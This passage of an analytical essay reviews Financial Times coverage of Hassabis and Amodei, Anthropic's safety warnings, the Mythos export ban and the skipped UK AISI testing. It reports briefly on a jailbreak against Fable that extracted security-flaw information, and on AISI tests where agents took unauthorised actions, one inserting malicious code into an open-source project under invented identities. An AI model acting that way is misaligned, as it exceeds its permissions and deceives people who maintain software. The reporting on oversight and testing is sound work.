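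Hassabis replied that such worries were "science fiction stories" and that dangerous systems were "very, very far in the future" compared with DeepMind's programs, which were then learning to play Atari games. He expected to know much more within ten years about how to give machines the right goals. Ahmed also asked why he had sold DeepMind to Google for £400mn a year earlier, even though DeepMind had plenty of money. Hassabis said he had come to think it was probably impossible to develop AI and build a multibillion-dollar business at the same time. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had suggested that he use what Google had already built and concentrate on research.

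Hassabis said he had secured safeguards before the sale. DeepMind would stay in London and be "semi-autonomous", and an ethics board would govern the use of its technology and rule out any military applications. He was still interviewing possible members and wouldn't name them. Ahmed asked whether staying independent would have given him better control, since he still had to report to Google's executives. Hassabis answered that he cared much more about research than building a company. Ahmed's question is more relevant today than that answer, given the Pentagon agreement of 2026 and the employees' demand for the kind of oversight Hassabis had described at lunch.

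The portrait is otherwise admiring. Ahmed called Hassabis "a modern polymath" and recounted his early life as a chess prodigy and games designer. Ahmed also found Hassabis convincing when he said money mattered little to him, although the sale had reportedly earned him around £80m.

John Thornhill's interview with Hassabis, published on 31 March 2024, focused on money, after ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment. Today in the Markets reproduces the text as *Huge AI funding leads to hype and ‘grifting’, warns DeepMind’s Hassabis*. In it, Hassabis complained that billions of dollars had brought hype "and maybe some grifting" to the field, as had happened with cryptocurrency, and that this was obscuring research he considered phenomenal. "AI's not hyped enough but in some senses it's too hyped," he said. Thornhill added that venture capital firms had invested $42.5bn in AI start-ups in 2023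 and that US regulators were already looking at companies that made false claims about AI.

Hassabis had an interest in the answer, because DeepMind competes with well-funded start-ups for staff and customers. He may also have had a stake in one of them, Anthropic, through an early investment that the FT disclosed two years later. The 2024 article does not mention any stake, though readers of an interview on AI investment would have wanted to know about one.

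Thornhill also reported that Hassabis saw about a 50 per cent chance of AGI within the next decade. He quoted without comment Hassabis's remark that this timeline "hasn't changed much since the start of DeepMind". The remark could mean that Hassabis had always expected AGI by roughly the same date, or that he had always given it even odds within ten years, in which case the date had slipped from 2020 to 2034.

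Safety takes up three of the article's twenty paragraphs. Hassabis said that AGI was too significant for Silicon Valley's "hacker approach" and called for a more scientific one. He welcomed the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety, on which he had advised, and the new safety institutes in Britain and the US. But he wanted governments to hurry because the technology was "exponentially improving". The article ends with SAFE, a DeepMind method that checks facts in the output of language models but, despite its name, does not address the larger dangers that had led Hassabis to call for haste. SAFE agreed with human checkers on 72 per cent of about 16,000 facts, at a twentieth of the cost.

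When the FT interviewed Hassabis again in January 2026, its first question was whether AI was a bubble. According to UnHerd (2026), a British opinion site, he said investors were backing companies with no visible product, which suggested an overheating market, but that this did not apply to the big companies. UnHerd dismissed most of his answers as "practiced blandishments". ITPro's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thinks startups are in the midst of* quotes him making a similar case for Google, which he said was in a great position even if investment fell, because it had its own chips and profitable products. His boss, Pichai, was less confident and had told the BBC that no company would be immune if the bubble burst, "including us".

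The Financial Times's opening question to Hassabis was about human extinction in 2015 and about an investment bubble in 2026. The change is partly due to format, since a long lunch leaves more room for philosophy than a news interview, and partly due to how much money had entered the field.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Pichai. ENIKOS's *Google* (2026), a Greek report from the same day, adds that Hassabis also became Alphabet's chief scientist, concentrating on AGI, and would give time to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis would stay in London and that the lab would keep its separate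 leadership and research autonomy.

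## How did the paper treat Anthropic's safety claims and Dario Amodei?

The FT has published several long pieces focused on Amodei. In a question-and-answer interview, Murgia asked him about "Machines of Loving Grace", his essay on the good AI could do, which The Decoder dates to October 2024. Thornhill's lunch with him followed in spring 2026. In mid-2026, Murgia wrote a cover profile for FT Weekend Magazine about whether Anthropic could keep its founding principles as it prepared to go public.

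Amodei has admitted that it is a struggle to balance safety with commercial pressure. He said so in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on for Fortune in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. On Tech Tonic, Criddle suggested judging which matters more to the company by looking at its "model welfare" team, which studies whether Anthropic's AI systems experience anything like anxiety or distress. She wondered whether such research would remain a priority as demand for the company's products grew.

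According to StationLM's transcript, Thornhill found Amodei intense and "laser focused" on developing superintelligence. Amodei mentioned "chaos agents" in the industry and suggested that FT readers might guess who they were.

### The January 2026 essay

On 26 January 2026 Amodei posted a second long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", this time about AI's dangers. The Irish Times carries the FT's news report on it in full as *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief*. Amodei expected "powerful AI", more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, within a few years. He feared that it might overpower humanity, help a lone attacker make a biological weapon, or keep a global dictatorship in power. He also expected large job losses and a concentration of wealth in Silicon Valley.

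The FT described Anthropic's own role at the start and end of the article. The first sentence describes the company as "among those pushing the frontiers of the technology", and the last paragraph reports its talks to raise $25bn or more. Business reporters often end with a company's latest funding, so the paragraph isn't an accusation. But it comes soon after Amodei's remark that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it, and that remark applies to his own company as much as any other.

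The middle of the article contains little scrutiny and quotes only Amodei. He claimed that AI would raise a "disturbed loner" to the ability of a virologist with a doctorate. A biologist could have told readers how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge and how much in laboratory skill. The FT mentioned that Amodei had clashed with David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, but did not explain Sacks's objections.

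Among other outlets, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gave a shorter timescale, "within a year or two", and stressed that Amodei was optimistic as long as AI companies and governments were candid about the risks. The Decoder included critics of Anthropic. Some accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200mn Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants.

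### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit one company and burden its competitors. After Anthropic reported the next month that Chinese state hackers had used Claude, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open-source models out of existence. Neither man was neutral, since Meta had released open models of its own and Sacks was a venture capitalist trying to stop states from regulating AI.

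Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company supported government policies it agreed with, proposed alternatives to the rest, and wanted to preserve America's lead in AI. Anthropic had also backed a Californian safety law whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500mn in annual revenue. A company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to support that threshold, although a law with such a threshold can still hurt open-source models from large companies such as Meta.

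With Mythos, the charge became that the warnings were a way to sell the product. Criddle set out this view on Tech Tonic and gave it some support. She distinguished finding flaws in software from writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws. Many models, including Anthropic's earlier ones, could already find flaws, but she thought the ability to write exploits was the significant advance. Thornhill was less persuaded by the marketing theory and called frightening people "rather a peculiar kind of marketing tool".

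Outside evidence supports Anthropic's claims about how capable Mythos was. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no commercial stake in the advanced models it tests, evaluated a preview version in April 2026. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. We can't tell from that result how much damage the model would do against a well-defended bank.

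The warnings also seem to be sincere. Drawing on his own interviews, Manthorpe argues in *Notes on Anthropic* that they come "directly from the top" rather than from the marketing department, and that the company doesn't mind publicity most firms would consider bad. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, responded to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

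The marketing charge is partly right, because even a sincere and accurate warning can help a company sell its product. Criddle made a more damaging point when she mentioned a Bloomberg investigation, which found that a group of people had accessed Mythos without permission. Anthropic's case for a restricted release depended on its ability to prevent such access.

### Counting the warnings

In June 2026 Clara Murray tried to measure how much Anthropic talks about danger. She compared statements by Anthropic and OpenAI, and by their chief executives, using lists of words connected with risk. She also used sentiment analysis, in which software rates how positive or negative a text is. Anthropic used about 5 risk words in every 1,000 and OpenAI about 0.6, a difference of roughly eight times. Murray also gave counts for individual words:

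| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's count as a multiple of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk | 336 | 30 | 11.2 |
| safeguard | 121 | 33 | 3.7 |
| vulnerability | 128 | 10 | 12.8 |

Raw counts depend on how much each company published, and the rates per 1,000 words correct for this. Together the three words appear 585 times for Anthropic and 73 times for OpenAI, a ratio of 8.0, while the ratio of the two rates is 8.3. If the counts and rates cover the same texts, the two collections were probably similar in length, which suggests that length was not the main cause of the difference in counts.

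A bigger problem is that the chosen words don't always signal a warning. "Vulnerability" is the ordinary technical term for a flaw in software, and Anthropic had just released a model whose main selling point was finding such flaws, so some of the 128 uses are likely to describe the product. The Pentagon had also formally designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and the company could hardly discuss the designation without using the word "risk". A "safeguard" is a protection, so a sentence containing it may be meant to reassure. Someone would need to read the sentences to separate these uses from real warnings. Sentiment software is a poor substitute because it may rate a calm account of a solved security problem as negative.

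Murray's more revealing finding is that Anthropic's rate in 2026 was about half what it had been in 2023, which means it used roughly 10 risk words per 1,000 that year. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the company emphasized danger more as its stock market listing approached, or with what Amodei wrote in January, that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic had far more products by 2026 and published more about them, which could halve its rate even if the number of warnings rose.

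Word frequency can't show whether the speakers believe their warnings or whether the warnings are true. It also can't explain why the US government decided that same month to restrict Anthropic's models. Showing that Anthropic's frequent talk about danger led to the restriction would require evidence of what officials were thinking, and the FT's reporting on the ban has some evidence of that.

### The export ban

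On Friday 12 June 2026 the US commerce department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for general customers, which Anthropic had released days earlier. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company suspended both models for everyone to be sure of complying, Duque (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* relies on Anthropic's description, according to which the government cited "national security authorities".

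The FT's report, which The Irish Times ran in full as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, traced the order to researchers at Amazon. They had found a possible jailbreak in Fable, a way around the model's built-in restrictions, that let users extract information about software security flaws. Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed the matter with US officials on the day of the order. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had good reason not to want the models banned.

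The article's sourcing varies. People familiar with the matter described the Amazon report and Jassy's conversation. Only one person, described as close to Anthropic, said the company had 90 minutes to comply and received no detailed explanation beforehand. The FT wrote that Jassy "is understood to have raised broader concerns" about advanced models in general, but did not attribute this to a source. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks.

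The jailbreak explains the timing of the ban, but other facts the FT reported suggest it was not the whole reason. Agencies within the commerce department had tested and approved Fable days before its release. Anthropic argued that rival models, including OpenAI's, could do the same thing, and the order did not cover those models. The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court. The military wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The administration said the dispute had nothing to do with the ban, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then linked the two in a post saying the episode proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out. The FT noted that the Pentagon was still using the company's best models.

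None of this shows that Anthropic's warnings caused the ban, but they did weaken its protest. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* points out that the company had publicly called the model too powerful to release and then released it. After describing the dangers in detail, Anthropic had to argue that this one was ordinary. The previous month, Criddle had distinguished finding flaws from writing exploits. If the jailbreak only helped users find flaws, which many models could already do, Anthropic could consistently call it ordinary while still worrying about Mythos's ability to write exploits.

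The FT's choice of experts favoured Anthropic. The only named independent expert in the article was Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University. She said that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks and that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the problem because they kept allied governments from using the model for cyber defence. Her objections are strong, but the article quotes no independent expert who argued that the government was right to act quickly on a security report. The paper's editorial soon afterwards also criticised the controls.

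Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) treated the ban mainly as a financial problem. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told Axios that businesses "can't rely on something that could be switched off". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre, thought the uncertainty would help open models, including Chinese ones, because no government can cut off a model that customers run themselves. The FT's report focused less on finance than one might have expected, and more on how Washington intended to oversee AI at all.

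Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists the decisions that came just before the ban. On 2 June 2026 an executive order asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety tests before release, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. Three days later a directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limited how the government used their technology. Amodei had also just published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complaining that politics moved too slowly for AI. In it he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in The Lord of the Rings who takes a day to say hello.

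The ban was short. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations after an official review.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later, Lucy Fisher and Murgia reported in the FT that the company had not let AISI test it before release. People familiar with the matter told them of concern at the institute and elsewhere in the British government. Comparable American organisations had received access, and UK officials feared that US labs were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration.

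Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, TNW and Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, do not describe a formal request from the institute. Several outlets used the word "declined", which suggests there was one. AISI depends on companies volunteering their models, so Anthropic may have refused a request or just not made the usual offer. The outlets also disagree about what was new. Jones calls it the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, whereas TNW attributes to the FT the larger claim that no major model had been withheld from the institute before.

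Anthropic gave no public reason. In its launch announcement, which Jones quotes and which came before the FT's story, the company said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, an ITPro article, that Anthropic had not responded to the site's questions. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release a few days earlier.

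The restriction to American users alone does not explain the decision. Ticong notes that AISI tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted it in the same way. In August the institute reported that AI agents in those tests had taken 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code. The testers had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, so ordinary customers would not have faced the same conditions.

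The sequence looks bad for Anthropic, since the institute exposed a problem in one model and then did not get access to its successor, though nobody has shown that the two events are connected. Anthropic had acknowledged the failures and tightened its monitoring. It also reported that in simulations Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and as Ticong explains, outside testers are most useful before a launch, when the company can still change the safeguards.

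Critics disagreed about who was to blame. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system and wanted independent testing to be compulsory. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing the most advanced models.

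Two weeks later, a Politico report supported the explanation that British officials had given the FT. According to the report, summarised by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House had asked both companies to keep their latest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, it probably also applied to Mythos 5.1, and AISI may have been able to test GPT-6 Astra because the American review had finished in time. ITPro's subheading nevertheless described the episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had "declined" to submit a model.
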